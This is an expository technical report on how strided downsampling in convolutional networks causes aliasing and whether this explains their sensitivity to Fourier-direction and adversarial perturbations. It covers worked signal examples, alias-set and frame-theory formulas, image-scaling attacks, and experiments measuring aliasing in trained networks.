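# Aliasing in Strided Downsampling and the Sensitivity of Convolutional Networks to Fourier Directions

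## What are aliasing, Fourier directions and adversarial perturbations?

Convolutional neural networks are trainable functions that work on images. They are best known for classification, where the network takes an image and outputs a score for each class. Each layer slides small filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The resulting grid of responses is called a feature map. Feature maps get smaller through the network, usually because a layer keeps only every second row and column, which is called subsampling.

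Subsampling a signal can turn fine detail into coarse structure that was not in the original, and this false structure cannot be distinguished from the real structure using the output alone. This effect, called aliasing, was known in signal processing long before convolutional networks existed. The textbook remedy is to blur the signal before subsampling it, but most convolutional networks skip this step.

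An attacker who can change every pixel by an imperceptible amount can usually make these same networks change their answer. A few researchers suspect that the lack of blurring before downsampling is part of the reason.

### Images as sums of sinusoids

Take one row of an image, with $N$ brightness values $x[0], \dots, x[N-1]$. The obvious description lists the values pixel by pixel. The Fourier transform is a different description of the same row, a list of how much of each sinusoid the row contains. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, treat it as a change of basis, one that loses no information. For $N$ samples, $N$ frequencies are enough: $2\pi k/N$ for $k = 0, 1, \dots, N-1$. The integer $k$ is the frequency index, and it counts the full cycles that the wave completes over the length of the row. The discrete Fourier transform and its inverse are

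$$X[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\, e^{-2\pi i kn/N}, \qquad x[n] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} X[k]\, e^{2\pi i kn/N}.$$

Each $X[k]$ is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave, and its angle gives the phase, which is where in its cycle the wave starts.

An index $N-k$ above $N/2$ can be read as the negative frequency $-k$, because at whole-number positions its wave oscillates as fast as the wave with index $k$ but in the opposite direction. Brightness values are real numbers, so the coefficients at $k$ and $N-k$ are complex conjugates. Any real wave below the top frequency therefore occupies two indices. The fastest oscillation the row can hold has index $N/2$, where the values alternate up and down from one pixel to the next.

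The Fourier basis patterns of an image are stripes, each identified by two indices, one per axis. The MIT lecture slides *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025) give the example of indices (3, −4), which produce three cycles across the image and four down it. The ratio of the indices sets the slant of the stripes. An image of $N \times N$ pixels is also a point in a space of $N^2$ dimensions, and adding a faint stripe pattern moves that point along what this report calls a Fourier direction. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, made these directions central to the study of how networks are fooled. They add each pattern together with its conjugate partner so that the altered image stays real-valued.

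Sinusoids are a natural choice here because, as Fleet and Jepson note, they are eigenfunctions of every linear, shift-invariant operation, including convolution. A convolution can change a wave's amplitude or phase but not its index $k$, whereas subsampling can change the index.

### A signal of length eight

The sampling theorem gives the rate at which one must sample a signal for the samples to determine it. According to *Sampling Theory* (Smith, 2007), a bandlimited signal, meaning one with no content above some highest frequency, can in principle be reconstructed from its samples without error. This requires a sampling rate of more than twice that highest frequency. Half the sampling rate is called the Nyquist frequency, and anything above it aliases. The theorem is usually named after Harry Nyquist, for a 1928 paper, or Claude Shannon, who revived interest in it after the Second World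 War.

The theorem concerns continuous signals, but the same limit applies to somebody who thins out samples that already exist. Take a row of eight pixels. Its Nyquist frequency is 4 cycles per row. Keep only positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the Nyquist frequency drops to 2. Here is what happens to four cosine waves:

| Frequency index | All eight samples | Samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
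| 1 | 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| 4 | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Frequency 3 has become identical to frequency 1. The alternating pattern of frequency 4, the finest detail that eight pixels can hold, has become a constant. No later computation can recover the original wave from the four remaining numbers, because different waves produce the same numbers.

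The bookkeeping behind this is short. Smith (2007), in *Downsampling Theorem (Aliasing Theorem)*, proves the general rule, which for eight samples and a factor of 2 reads

$$Y[k] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(X[k] + X[k+4]\big), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, 3,$$

where $Y$ is the transform of the shortened row. Indices 0 and 4 land in the same place, as do 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7. Each such pair is an alias set. The cosine of frequency 3 occupies indices 3 and 5. Index 5 lands on 1, index 3 stays at 3, and in a row of four samples the indices 1 and 3 are the two halves of a wave with a single cycle.

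The downsampled result also depends on phase. With a sine in place of the cosine, frequency 3 leaves the samples 0, −1, 0, 1 and frequency 1 leaves 0, 1, 0, −1, so the copy is inverted. The same effect makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards, an example that *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) also uses. Shifting the alternating pattern by one pixel changes the surviving samples from all +1 to all −1, so a shift that nobody would notice turns the result from uniformly bright to uniformly dark.

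An anti-aliasing filter is a low-pass filter that removes everything above the new Nyquist frequency before downsampling discards samples. In the example, it would remove frequencies 3 and 4, and both rows would come out as zeros. The fine detail is lost with or without the filter, but with it, any low-frequency content in the output was already low-frequency in the input.

### How networks shrink their feature maps

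Designers downsample partly to save parameters and computation (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2020, *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*). *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason: convolution filters extract local texture from the image and from every later feature map, and downsampling lets the network go beyond texture to relations between parts, objects and whole scenes. Three types of layer perform downsampling.

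A strided convolution evaluates its filter only at every $s$-th position, where $s$ is the stride, most often 2. This gives the same result as applying the filter at every position and then keeping only every $s$-th output. Grabinski and colleagues point out that software often implements it this way.

Max pooling takes the largest value in each small window. Zhang observed that this operation can also be split into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then subsampling, and much of the later work builds on this observation. In his example, max pooling with windows of two and a stride of two turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is shifted by one pixel, the output becomes 1, 1, 1, 1 and the pattern is lost.

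Average pooling takes the mean of each window, which amounts to a crude blur followed by subsampling. The blur is a leaky low-pass filter. On the eight-pixel row, averaging neighbouring pairs removes the alternating pattern completely, but it keeps frequency 3 at about 38% of its strength, compared with 92% for frequency 1.

Early convolutional networks used average pooling, which gave them some protection against aliasing. According to *Frequency Pooling* (2021), designers switched to max pooling and strided convolution because they gave better accuracy. Zhang adds that people saw blurring and max pooling as alternatives, although a max-pooling layer can blur after taking the maximum and before subsampling. He also notes that a low-pass filter in the wrong place lowers accuracy. Bad sampling also seemed harmless, and according to Grabinski and colleagues, the field largely ignored it until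 robustness began to attract attention.

Blurring the input image once, at the start, is not enough to prevent aliasing in a convolutional network. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, explain that this would work in a purely linear system, but that networks contain nonlinear steps, which can create new high frequencies. The most common such step is the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. It turns a cosine of frequency 2 on eight pixels, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, into 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The output contains the alternating pattern of frequency 4, which was absent from the input. A network could avoid the problem by never subsampling, but Azulay and Weiss consider the computation this requires unfeasible for larger images.

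### Adversarial and universal perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$ that makes the network misclassify $x + \delta$, although a person would see the same picture. Two common measures of the size of $\delta$ are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

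CIFAR-10 is a dataset of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. A popular ℓ∞ limit on this dataset is 8/255, which lets an attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to eight steps. Each image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation that changes all of them by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of about 1.7. A common ℓ2 limit is 0.5, which allows much less change in total but lets the attacker concentrate it in one place, even moving a single value by half of its range.

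An attack is a procedure that searches for a harmful $\delta$ within a limit $\varepsilon$. Grabinski and colleagues set out the ones that matter here. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss $L$, the quantity that training minimises, with respect to the image, and takes one full-sized step in the direction that raises it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

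where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same sort, recomputes the gradient each time and clips the total back to the limit; restarts from random points make it stronger. AutoAttack is an ensemble of several attacks, one of them an adaptive version of PGD, and serves as a standard benchmark.

All of these attacks search for adversarial perturbations and can miss ones that exist. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack, is therefore an upper bound on the share it would classify correctly under every allowed perturbation, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

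A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes a network's predictions for a large share of all inputs. The usual score for it is the fool ratio, the percentage of inputs whose predicted class changes. The fool ratio counts these changes whether or not the original prediction was right, so it is not simply one minus robust accuracy. A single faint sinusoid over the whole image is a perturbation along a Fourier direction, and it is about the simplest candidate for a universal perturbation.

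The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x + \delta, y; \theta).$$

The inner maximisation is an attack within the allowed set $\Delta$, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. Grabinski and colleagues say that adversarial training typically increases training time by a factor of seven to fifteen, which is one reason an architectural fix would be welcome.

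### The hypothesis, in three parts

In *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) suspect that adversarial perturbations exist partly because networks alias. They argue that a stride of 2 keeps only the pixels in even rows and columns, so an attacker can focus on changing those and use the discarded pixels to disguise the result.

Adding the alternating pattern at strength $\varepsilon$ to the eight-pixel row leaves its average brightness unchanged, but after subsampling without a filter, the whole row is brighter by $\varepsilon$. An attacker could get the same output by brightening all eight pixels by $\varepsilon$, which has the same ℓ∞ size. Under ℓ∞, then, aliasing hides the brightness change in the input but doesn't make it larger. Under ℓ2, aliasing allows a smaller perturbation, because brightening only the four surviving pixels has size $2\varepsilon$,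 compared with about $2.8\varepsilon$ for all eight. In two dimensions, where one pixel in four survives, brightening only the surviving pixels halves the ℓ2 size. Real layers filter before they subsample, and a filter that amplifies high frequencies could make aliasing more useful to an attacker than it is here.

The hypothesis bundles together three claims that researchers can test apart.

1. **Trained networks alias.** A missing filter does not prove it. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, point out that convolutional layers could in principle learn anti-aliasing filters for themselves. The test is to compare the frequency content of feature maps just before and just after each subsampling step.
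2. **Harmful perturbations exploit the aliasing.** If they do, they should have much of their strength at frequencies that fold onto others. A network could alias heavily while attacks work through low frequencies that pass every layer unaliased.
3. **Removing the aliasing reduces vulnerability.** Here one replaces the downsampling layers, retrains the network and attacks it again. A negative result would not show that attacks never used aliasing, since an attacker who loses one route may find another. A positive result is ambiguous as well: a low-pass filter removes high-frequency information along with the aliasing, and a new layer may alter which solutions gradient training prefers (its implicit bias), which could affect robustness by itself.

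## What does a strided convolution do to each frequency of its input?

The eight-pixel example in the previous section used subsampling alone. A strided convolution also applies a filter, which changes the strength of each frequency before subsampling adds some of them together. One formula describes both the filtering and the subsampling.

### The alias-set formula

Suppose a filter $h$ is applied to a row $x$ of $N$ samples with a stride $s$ that divides $N$. The derivation treats filtering and subsampling as separate steps, as Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025) do in *Aliasing in Convnets*. It assumes circular padding, so a filter that runs off one end of the row re-enters at the other.

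The convolution multiplies each frequency by a number of its own, which gives a filtered row $v$ with

$$V[j] = H[j]\,X[j], \qquad H[j] = \sum_{n} h[n]\, e^{-2\pi i jn/N}.$$

$H$ is the filter's frequency response. The filter multiplies the amplitude of frequency $j$ by the magnitude of $H[j]$ and shifts its phase by the angle of $H[j]$.

Subsampling then keeps $y[m] = v[sm]$, which leaves $N/s$ samples. Their transform is

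$$Y[k] = \sum_{m=0}^{N/s-1} v[sm]\, e^{-2\pi i k(sm)/N}.$$

This sum visits only the positions that are multiples of $s$. To rewrite it as a sum over all positions, one needs a factor that equals 1 at multiples of $s$ and 0 everywhere else. An average of $s$ waves has this property:

$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_{l=0}^{s-1} e^{-2\pi i ln/s} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ divides } n,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

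When $s$ divides $n$, every term is 1. Otherwise the terms lie evenly spaced around the unit circle and cancel. Multiplying by this factor and merging the exponents gives

$$Y[k] = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{l=0}^{s-1} H\!\left[k + l\tfrac{N}{s}\right] X\!\left[k + l\tfrac{N}{s}\right], \qquad k = 0, \dots, \tfrac{N}{s}-1.$$

The indices in the sum are all the $j$ that leave remainder $k$ when divided by $N/s$, and they form the alias set of $k$. Every input frequency belongs to exactly one alias set. The terms are complex numbers, so they can reinforce or cancel one another, and the output contains only their sum.

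For images, *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) gives the two-dimensional rule, which sums over shifts along both axes and scales the result by $1/s^2$. A stride of 2 therefore combines four input frequencies into each output frequency. For example, alternating light and dark columns, alternating rows, a one-pixel checkerboard and uniform brightness all contribute to the same output coefficient, the mean. To avoid aliasing, the filtered map must contain almost nothing above the new Nyquist frequency on either axis, which leaves a quarter of the frequency plane when the stride is 2.

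Arya and colleagues needed the rule to explain a grid pattern in the contribution maps of B-cos networks on chest X-rays. B-cos networks are classifiers designed so that these maps show how much each pixel contributed to a decision. They traced the grid to the networks' strided convolutions, and it disappeared when they replaced these with anti-aliased downsampling.

### The most sensitive directions of a linear network

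Tsuzuku and Sato start from an older hypothesis that networks are easy to fool because they behave much like linear functions. They ask which input directions a linear convolutional network amplifies most.

The singular value decomposition of any linear map gives a set of perpendicular input directions, the right singular vectors, whose outputs are also perpendicular. Each direction has a gain, its singular value, which is the length of the output divided by the length of the input. The direction with the largest gain is the most sensitive, because no other perturbation of the same ℓ2 size moves the output further.

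Their Proposition 2 covers a stack of convolutional layers with stride 1 and no activation functions. A layer usually has several channels, so $H[j]$ becomes a small matrix that mixes the channels at frequency $j$ without affecting other frequencies. Stacking layers multiplies the matrices for each frequency together. The whole network therefore splits into a separate block for each frequency, and the singular vectors can be found within each block. Each singular vector is a single sinusoid with a fixed weighting across the input channels, which for a colour image means a pattern of tinted stripes. Propositions 3 and 4 extend the result to skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, and to normalisation layers at test time, neither of which mixes frequencies.

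Proposition 5 adds the stride. Subsampling ties together the blocks of one alias set and no others, so the singular vectors become combinations of the frequencies within one alias set. Average pooling is a special case, since it is a strided convolution with equal weights. (The proof drops the constant in front of the sum. That rescales every gain by the same factor and leaves the directions as they are.)

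A convolutional network can be sensitive to Fourier directions without aliasing. Every linear map has a most sensitive direction, and in a linear network with no stride, that direction is a pure sinusoid because the network applies the same filters at every position. Aliasing makes the most sensitive directions less pure by mixing these sinusoids with their alias partners.

Tsuzuku and Sato fooled trained networks with single sinusoids, in experiments covered in a later section. Proposition 2 predicts such a result at least as well as Proposition 5 does, so the result alone is not evidence that aliasing is the cause. Stronger evidence would be a perturbation with components at frequencies $N/s$ apart, with their phases matched so that they add up after subsampling.

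The amount of blending to expect depends on the total stride. After one layer with stride 2, an alias set of an image has four members, and the best single frequency has at least half the gain of the best combination. It has exactly half when all four members have equal gains. Five such layers shrink an image from 224 × 224 to 7 × 7. Each of the 49 output frequencies then combines 1,024 input frequencies, and the best single frequency is guaranteed only 1/32 of the gain of the best combination. Tsuzuku and Sato refer to a combination of "a few" Fourier basis functions, which describes one layer much better than a deep network.

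The propositions also do not identify which frequency has the largest gain, since that depends on the filters and therefore on training. They describe how far the output moves, not whether the predicted class changes.

### Two frequencies, one output

This example uses $N = 8$, $s = 2$ and the filter $[1, -1]$, one of the simplest edge detectors, which subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour.

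Gains are easier to read in unitary normalisation, which divides the transform of a length-$N$ signal by $\sqrt{N}$ so that the coefficients have the same ℓ2 norm as the signal. The factor $1/s$ in the formula then becomes $1/\sqrt{s}$. With $s = 2$, frequency $j$ on its own has gain $|H[j]|/\sqrt{2}$, where $|H[j]| = 2|\sin(\pi j/8)|$ for this filter.

Frequencies 1 and 5 form one alias set, and both arrive at output frequency 1. Their gains are 0.541 and 1.307. The best combination weights each frequency in proportion to its gain and aligns the phases, which gives

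$$\sqrt{0.541^2 + 1.307^2} = 1.414.$$

A real-valued input must also contain the conjugate partners 7 and 3, which have the same gains. One row that reaches the maximum is 1, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0, −1. The layer turns it into 2, 0, −2, 0, which increases its length from 2 to 2.83. About 85% of the input's squared length lies in frequency 3 (indices 3 and 5), and 15% lies in frequency 1 (indices 1 and 7).

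Now insert a small blur, $[1, 2, 1]/4$, before the subsampling step. It multiplies frequency $j$ by $\cos^2(\pi j/8)$.

| | Gain of frequency 1 | Gain of frequency 5 | Gain of best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter $[1,-1]$, stride 2 | 0.541 | 1.307 | 1.414 |
| Same, with blur before subsampling | 0.462 | 0.191 | 0.500 |

Suppose an attacker wants to produce a certain slow wave in the output. Without aliasing, the attacker must put frequency 1 into the input, where the gain is 0.541. If the attacker can also use the alias partner, the gain rises to 1.414, so a perturbation 2.6 times smaller produces the same wave. In this example, a filter that amplifies high frequencies does make aliasing more useful to an attacker, a possibility the previous section left open. With the blur, the partner adds only 8% to the gain.

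Some of the improvement comes from the blur also weakening frequency 1. A perfect low-pass filter would remove frequency 5 and leave frequency 1 at 0.541, so the best gain would be 0.541, slightly above the small blur's 0.500. Even in this toy example, the improvement combines less aliasing with a weaker response to all frequencies.

The sensitivity to fine detail comes from the edge filter, not from subsampling. Without a stride, the same filter has a gain of 1.848 at frequency 5, higher than any in the table. Subsampling only discards entries of a vector, so it can't increase the vector's norm. The stride moves the filter's response from a high frequency to a low one, where later layers can't distinguish it from real structure in the image.

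Whether aliasing matters in a deep network therefore depends largely on the later layers. If those layers don't respond to high frequencies, a high-frequency perturbation can affect them only because aliasing turns it into a lower frequency. An attacker has little need for aliasing if the layers respond to high frequencies anyway.

With a single output channel, the alias set also contains a direction that has no effect on the output. One combination of frequencies 1 and 5 passes through the layer, and the perpendicular combination has a gain of exactly zero. An attacker can add any amount of the perpendicular combination without changing the output, so it can help to disguise an attack in the same way as the discarded pixels discussed earlier.

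### Attacks that need no trained network

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba illustrate their hypothesis by attacking a system with no learned parameters. It computes the horizontal gradient of an image with a strided convolution, similar to the example above but in two dimensions. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit on CIFAR-10. Adding a high-frequency pattern that a viewer cannot make out changes the output dramatically.

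The filter $[1, -1]$ with stride 2 shows how this is possible. For any target row $t[m]$ with values between −1 and 1, adding $\varepsilon\, t[m]$ to pixel $2m$ and subtracting it from the pixel to the left changes the output by exactly $2\varepsilon\, t[m]$, so the target appears in the output at twice the size of each pixel change. With $\varepsilon = 16/255$, the output changes by up to 32/255, about an eighth of the brightness range. This is large for an edge map, which is close to zero wherever the image is smooth. In the input, the two pixels in each pair change by opposite amounts, which largely cancel for a viewer at normal distance.

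Fourier transforms of each stage in their demonstration confirm this account. Before subsampling, the attack sits at the borders of the frequency plane, where the highest frequencies are, well away from the image's content near the centre. Subsampling folds the attack onto the centre, where it overlaps with the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba argue that a low-pass filter before subsampling could remove the attack with little effect on the image, because natural images contain mostly low and middle frequencies.

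The toy example shows that an attack can work through aliasing, but not that attacks on trained networks do. Its gradient filter is about the most favourable case, since the filter's gain is highest at the frequencies that alias. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba claim only that it is plausible that attacks on trained networks work this way, because the hand-made attack, like gradient-based ones, is invisible to people and changes the feature maps drastically.

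A real attack of this type exploits the resizing step before the network. Classifiers mostly expect inputs of a fixed size, often 224 × 224 pixels, so software shrinks larger photographs first. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed how to alter a photograph so that it still looks like the original at full size but becomes a different picture when shrunk. Their attack worked on applications built with popular deep learning frameworks and on mainstream web browsers. It also caused misclassifications in cloud services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, which did not disclose how they scaled images.

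The shrunken image shows something different from the original, so even a perfectly robust classifier would give the answer the attacker wants.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the cause to the same two steps as above, convolution and subsampling, and described the attack as "targeted aliasing". Two numbers matter. One is the scaling ratio $\beta$, the number of source pixels per output pixel along an axis. The other is the kernel width $\sigma$, the number of source pixels that the scaling filter covers. If both are the same on the two axes, the share of source pixels that influence the result is at most

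$$r \le \left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

Nearest-neighbour scaling copies single pixels, so $\sigma = 1$. At a ratio of 4, one pixel in sixteen determines the entire small image, so the attacker can leave the other fifteen unchanged.

At the time, OpenCV and TensorFlow used the same kernel width at every scaling ratio, 2 for bilinear and 4 for bicubic scaling. Pillow widened the kernel along with the ratio for everything except nearest-neighbour scaling. Quiring and colleagues attacked all three libraries when they were used to scale images for VGG19, a standard image classifier. The network assigned the attacker's class almost every time, and the lowest success rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear scaling.

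Quiring and colleagues showed attacked images to 36 participants. The participants missed most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow at scaling ratios above 5, but they always spotted the hidden picture with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling. An attacker can still force the output when the kernel is wider, but must change so many pixels that people notice. Area scaling, which averages every pixel under the kernel and so acts as a low-pass filter, gave strong protection in all three libraries.

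In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) report that they can reliably detect attacks that replace the whole scaled image, even when the attacker knows about the detector. Protecting the scaling step does not remove the classifier's own vulnerabilities, however. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes an attack that targets both together, and finds most existing scaling defences ineffective against it.

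Scaling attacks are an extreme case and only partly carry over to the layers inside a network. A 3 × 3 convolution with a stride of 2 has $\sigma/\beta = 1.5$, so its windows overlap and it reads every pixel. A 1 × 1 convolution with a stride of 2, common in the shortcut connections of residual networks, reads only one position in four and is closer to nearest-neighbour scaling. Scaling attacks can also change a few pixels by far more than a small limit such as 8/255 would allow.

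### Aliasing and numerical stability

So far the gains belonged to one filter at a time, but a layer has many filters. Haider and colleagues ask how much a strided layer as a whole can stretch or shrink its input, using frame theory, the mathematics of representations that have more coefficients than they strictly need. Take $M$ filters $h_1, \dots, h_M$ with outputs $y_1, \dots, y_M$. The layer is a frame if there are constants $0 < A \le B$ such that, for every input $x$,

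$$A\|x\|^2 \;\le\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \|y_m\|^2 \;\le\; B\|x\|^2.$$

The best possible $A$ and $B$ are the squares of the smallest and largest gains. If they are equal, the frame is tight and the layer scales every direction by the same factor. If both are 1, the frame is a Parseval frame and the layer preserves length. A perturbation cannot grow in such a layer, so other researchers have trained networks towards this property, hoping for stable gradients and robustness to attack.

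The bounds depend on what Haider and colleagues call aliasing terms. In the notation used here they are, for $n = 0, \dots, s-1$,

$$G_n[k] = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \overline{H_m[k]}\; H_m\!\left[k - n\tfrac{N}{s}\right].$$

$G_0[k]$ is the combined response of all filters to frequency $k$. The terms with $n \ge 1$ measure how far the filters, taken together, confuse $k$ with an alias partner. Their theorem gives the bounds

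$$A = \min_k \Big(G_0[k] - \sum_{n\ge1} |G_n[k]|\Big), \qquad B = \max_k \Big(G_0[k] + \sum_{n\ge1} |G_n[k]|\Big),$$

where a positive $A$ guarantees that the layer is a frame. The estimate is cautious, and a layer can be a frame even when this $A$ comes out zero or negative. The layer is tight exactly when $G_0$ is the same at every frequency and all the other terms vanish.

For the single filter $[1, -1]$ with stride 2, $G_0$ is 0.293 at frequency 1 and 1.707 at frequency 5, which are the squares of the two gains found earlier. $|G_1|$ is 0.707 at both frequencies. The theorem's upper bound on the squared gain is 2.414, and the true maximum is 2. There is no positive lower bound $A$, because one filter with stride 2 discards half of the input's dimensions.

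Adding a second filter, $[1, 1]$, which sums neighbouring pixels, makes $G_0$ equal to 2 at every frequency. The $G_1$ contributions of the two filters have opposite signs and cancel. The pair is therefore a tight frame, with a gain of 1.414 in every direction. But each filter still aliases on its own, and frequency 5 still appears at output frequency 1 in both channels.

Aliasing in the frame-theoretic sense is thus a property of the whole set of filters, so a layer can be free of it even when every one of its feature maps is aliased. An anti-aliasing filter instead removes aliasing from each map separately, and a network could have either this filtering or cancellation across channels without the other. The cancellation holds only for the channels taken together, so a ReLU or a later layer that weights the channels unequally can undo it.

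Before training, wide layers are close to tight frames. Haider and colleagues derive the statistics of the aliasing terms for random filters with zero mean. If the filter length is a multiple of the stride, the terms with $n \ge 1$ are zero on average. With suitable scaling, their variance is between $1/M$ and $2/M$ for $M$ filters, which is at most 0.25 for 8 filters and 0.008 for 256. Large aliasing terms in a trained wide layer are therefore probably a result of training.

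They also propose to suppress the terms directly by adding them to the training loss. In tests on small linear layers, this produced a Parseval frame to machine precision and was up to 32 times faster to compute than the usual penalty. They ran no adversarial attacks and leave training a full-sized network this way to future work.

Many real layers cannot be frames. A layer that goes from 64 channels to 128 while halving the height and width of the feature map has half as many outputs as inputs, so at least half of the input directions have a gain of zero. At best, the remaining gains are equal.

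### Limits of the linear analysis

Tsuzuku and Sato's propositions and the frame-theoretic results both assume circular padding. Most networks pad with zeros, which changes the outputs near the border. For a 3 × 3 filter with stride 1, this affects about 2% of positions on a 224 × 224 image and 24 of 49 on a 7 × 7 map, where an analysis in terms of sinusoids is only roughly accurate.

Linearity is the more serious assumption. Without it, subsampling still adds up the frequencies of any feature map in alias sets, but the formula no longer relates those frequencies to the ones in the network's input. In a small neighbourhood of a given image, a ReLU network without max pooling is exactly linear, because each ReLU either passes its value or blocks it. But the pattern of passing and blocking differs from position to position. Sinusoids were the most sensitive directions because the network treated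 every position alike, and that no longer holds. The pattern also creates new frequencies, as in the earlier ReLU example.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba estimate how high these new frequencies can be. Applying a polynomial of degree $p$ to every value of a signal multiplies its highest frequency by at most $p$, and a polynomial of degree 4 approximates the ReLU with a mean squared error below 1% on normally distributed values. Under this approximation, a ReLU can create frequencies up to four times as high as the highest in its input. Frequencies too high for the pixel grid to represent alias even without subsampling.

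They found no comparable low-degree approximation for max pooling, and Tsuzuku and Sato's propositions do not cover it. Tsuzuku and Sato also concede that the linear approximation may be poor for deep networks. They claim only that some Fourier directions should still disturb the hidden layers strongly.

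## Do trained networks alias, and do robust networks alias less?

How much a strided layer aliases depends on its learned filters. If aliasing reduces accuracy, gradient descent may make some of these filters low-pass. Ribeiro and Schön ran two experiments to test whether this happens.

### Telling frequencies apart

In the first experiment, networks classify oscillating patterns by frequency. Each input is a 32 × 32 image, the product of one cosine wave running down the rows and another running across the columns. Each wave has a random phase, and every pixel has added random noise between $-A/2$ and $A/2$. Each wave also has one of 20 evenly spaced frequencies, from zero to just below the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent, giving 20 × 20 = 400 classes. The networks were trained on 20,000 images and tested on 10,000 new ones.

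The residual networks in this experiment downsample twice. If the images themselves were reduced to every fourth row and column, only six groups of frequencies per axis, 36 in all, would be distinguishable, and no classifier could score above 9%. But a 20-layer residual network scored 99.2% at $A = 1$. Extra channels helped when the noise was strong, while extra layers did not help and sometimes hurt.

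Ribeiro and Schön suspect that redundancy between channels explains the result. The two filters from the previous section show how it could. The edge filter $[1, -1]$ responds 2.4 times as strongly to frequency 5 as to its alias partner, frequency 1, and the summing filter $[1, 1]$ does the reverse. A later layer can distinguish the two frequencies by comparing the channels, so the network as a whole can lose little information even when every channel aliases.

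The residual networks also beat fully connected networks, which never downsample. That comparison is weaker evidence, because a fully connected network has to learn the same pattern separately for every position. The task also directly rewards a network for keeping frequencies apart, which image classification does not.

### Aliasing inside an image classifier

The second experiment looks inside ResNet34, a 34-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network classifies 73.3% of test images correctly and downsamples at seven points, counting those in its skip connections. At each point, Ribeiro and Schön compare every channel just before and just after subsampling. Each output frequency has four possible contributors, the members of its alias set. A contributor counts as significant if its magnitude exceeds a tenth of the strongest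 output coefficient, and the output frequency then falls into one of four categories:

- **No pass:** no contributor is significant.
- **Non-aliased:** the only significant contributor is the one that had this low frequency to begin with.
- **Aliased:** the only significant contributor is a higher frequency that folded down.
- **Aliased-tangled:** several contributors are significant, and the output contains only their sum.

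Roughly half of all frequency components were aliased, and most of these were tangled. The share was highest in the last layers. The network from the first experiment reached 99.2% accuracy, yet more than half of its components were aliased. So these networks did not learn to prevent aliasing, even where they learned to perform well despite it.

The figure of one half depends on a lenient threshold. Subsampling divides the sum of the four contributors by four, so a frequency counts as significant if it supplies as little as one fortieth of the strongest output coefficient. The figure is also a count of affected frequencies, and the aliased share of the signal's energy could be much smaller. The published definition treats only the first block of the Fourier transform as non-aliased, although the conjugate partner of a slow wave is at the far end (index 7 for frequency 1 in a row of eight).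 Taken literally, the definition would put some slow waves in the aliased category. The tangled category is unaffected because it depends only on how many contributors are significant.

Correctly and incorrectly classified images had almost the same distribution across the four categories. When Ribeiro and Schön attacked the network with 100 steps of PGD under an ℓ∞ limit, the share of aliased components rose slightly. They concluded that aliasing does not seem to be the main weakness the attack exploits.

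This counts against the hypothesis, though less than it may seem to. Half of the components already alias before the attack, so an attacker can change their phase or strength without increasing the number that alias. A stricter test would follow the perturbation through the layer and measure how much of its effect on the output comes from aliased frequencies.

### Which layers could learn a filter

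Some layers cannot learn an anti-aliasing filter. Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) point out in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* that a kernel of size 1 has a flat frequency response. It has a single weight $h[0]$ per pair of input and output channels, so $H[j] = h[0]$ for every $j$, and it scales fine and coarse detail equally. This applies to the strided 1 × 1 shortcuts of residual networks. Such a convolution can mix channels, which would cancel a high frequency if two channels happened to contain it with opposite signs, but it cannot smooth any individual channel.

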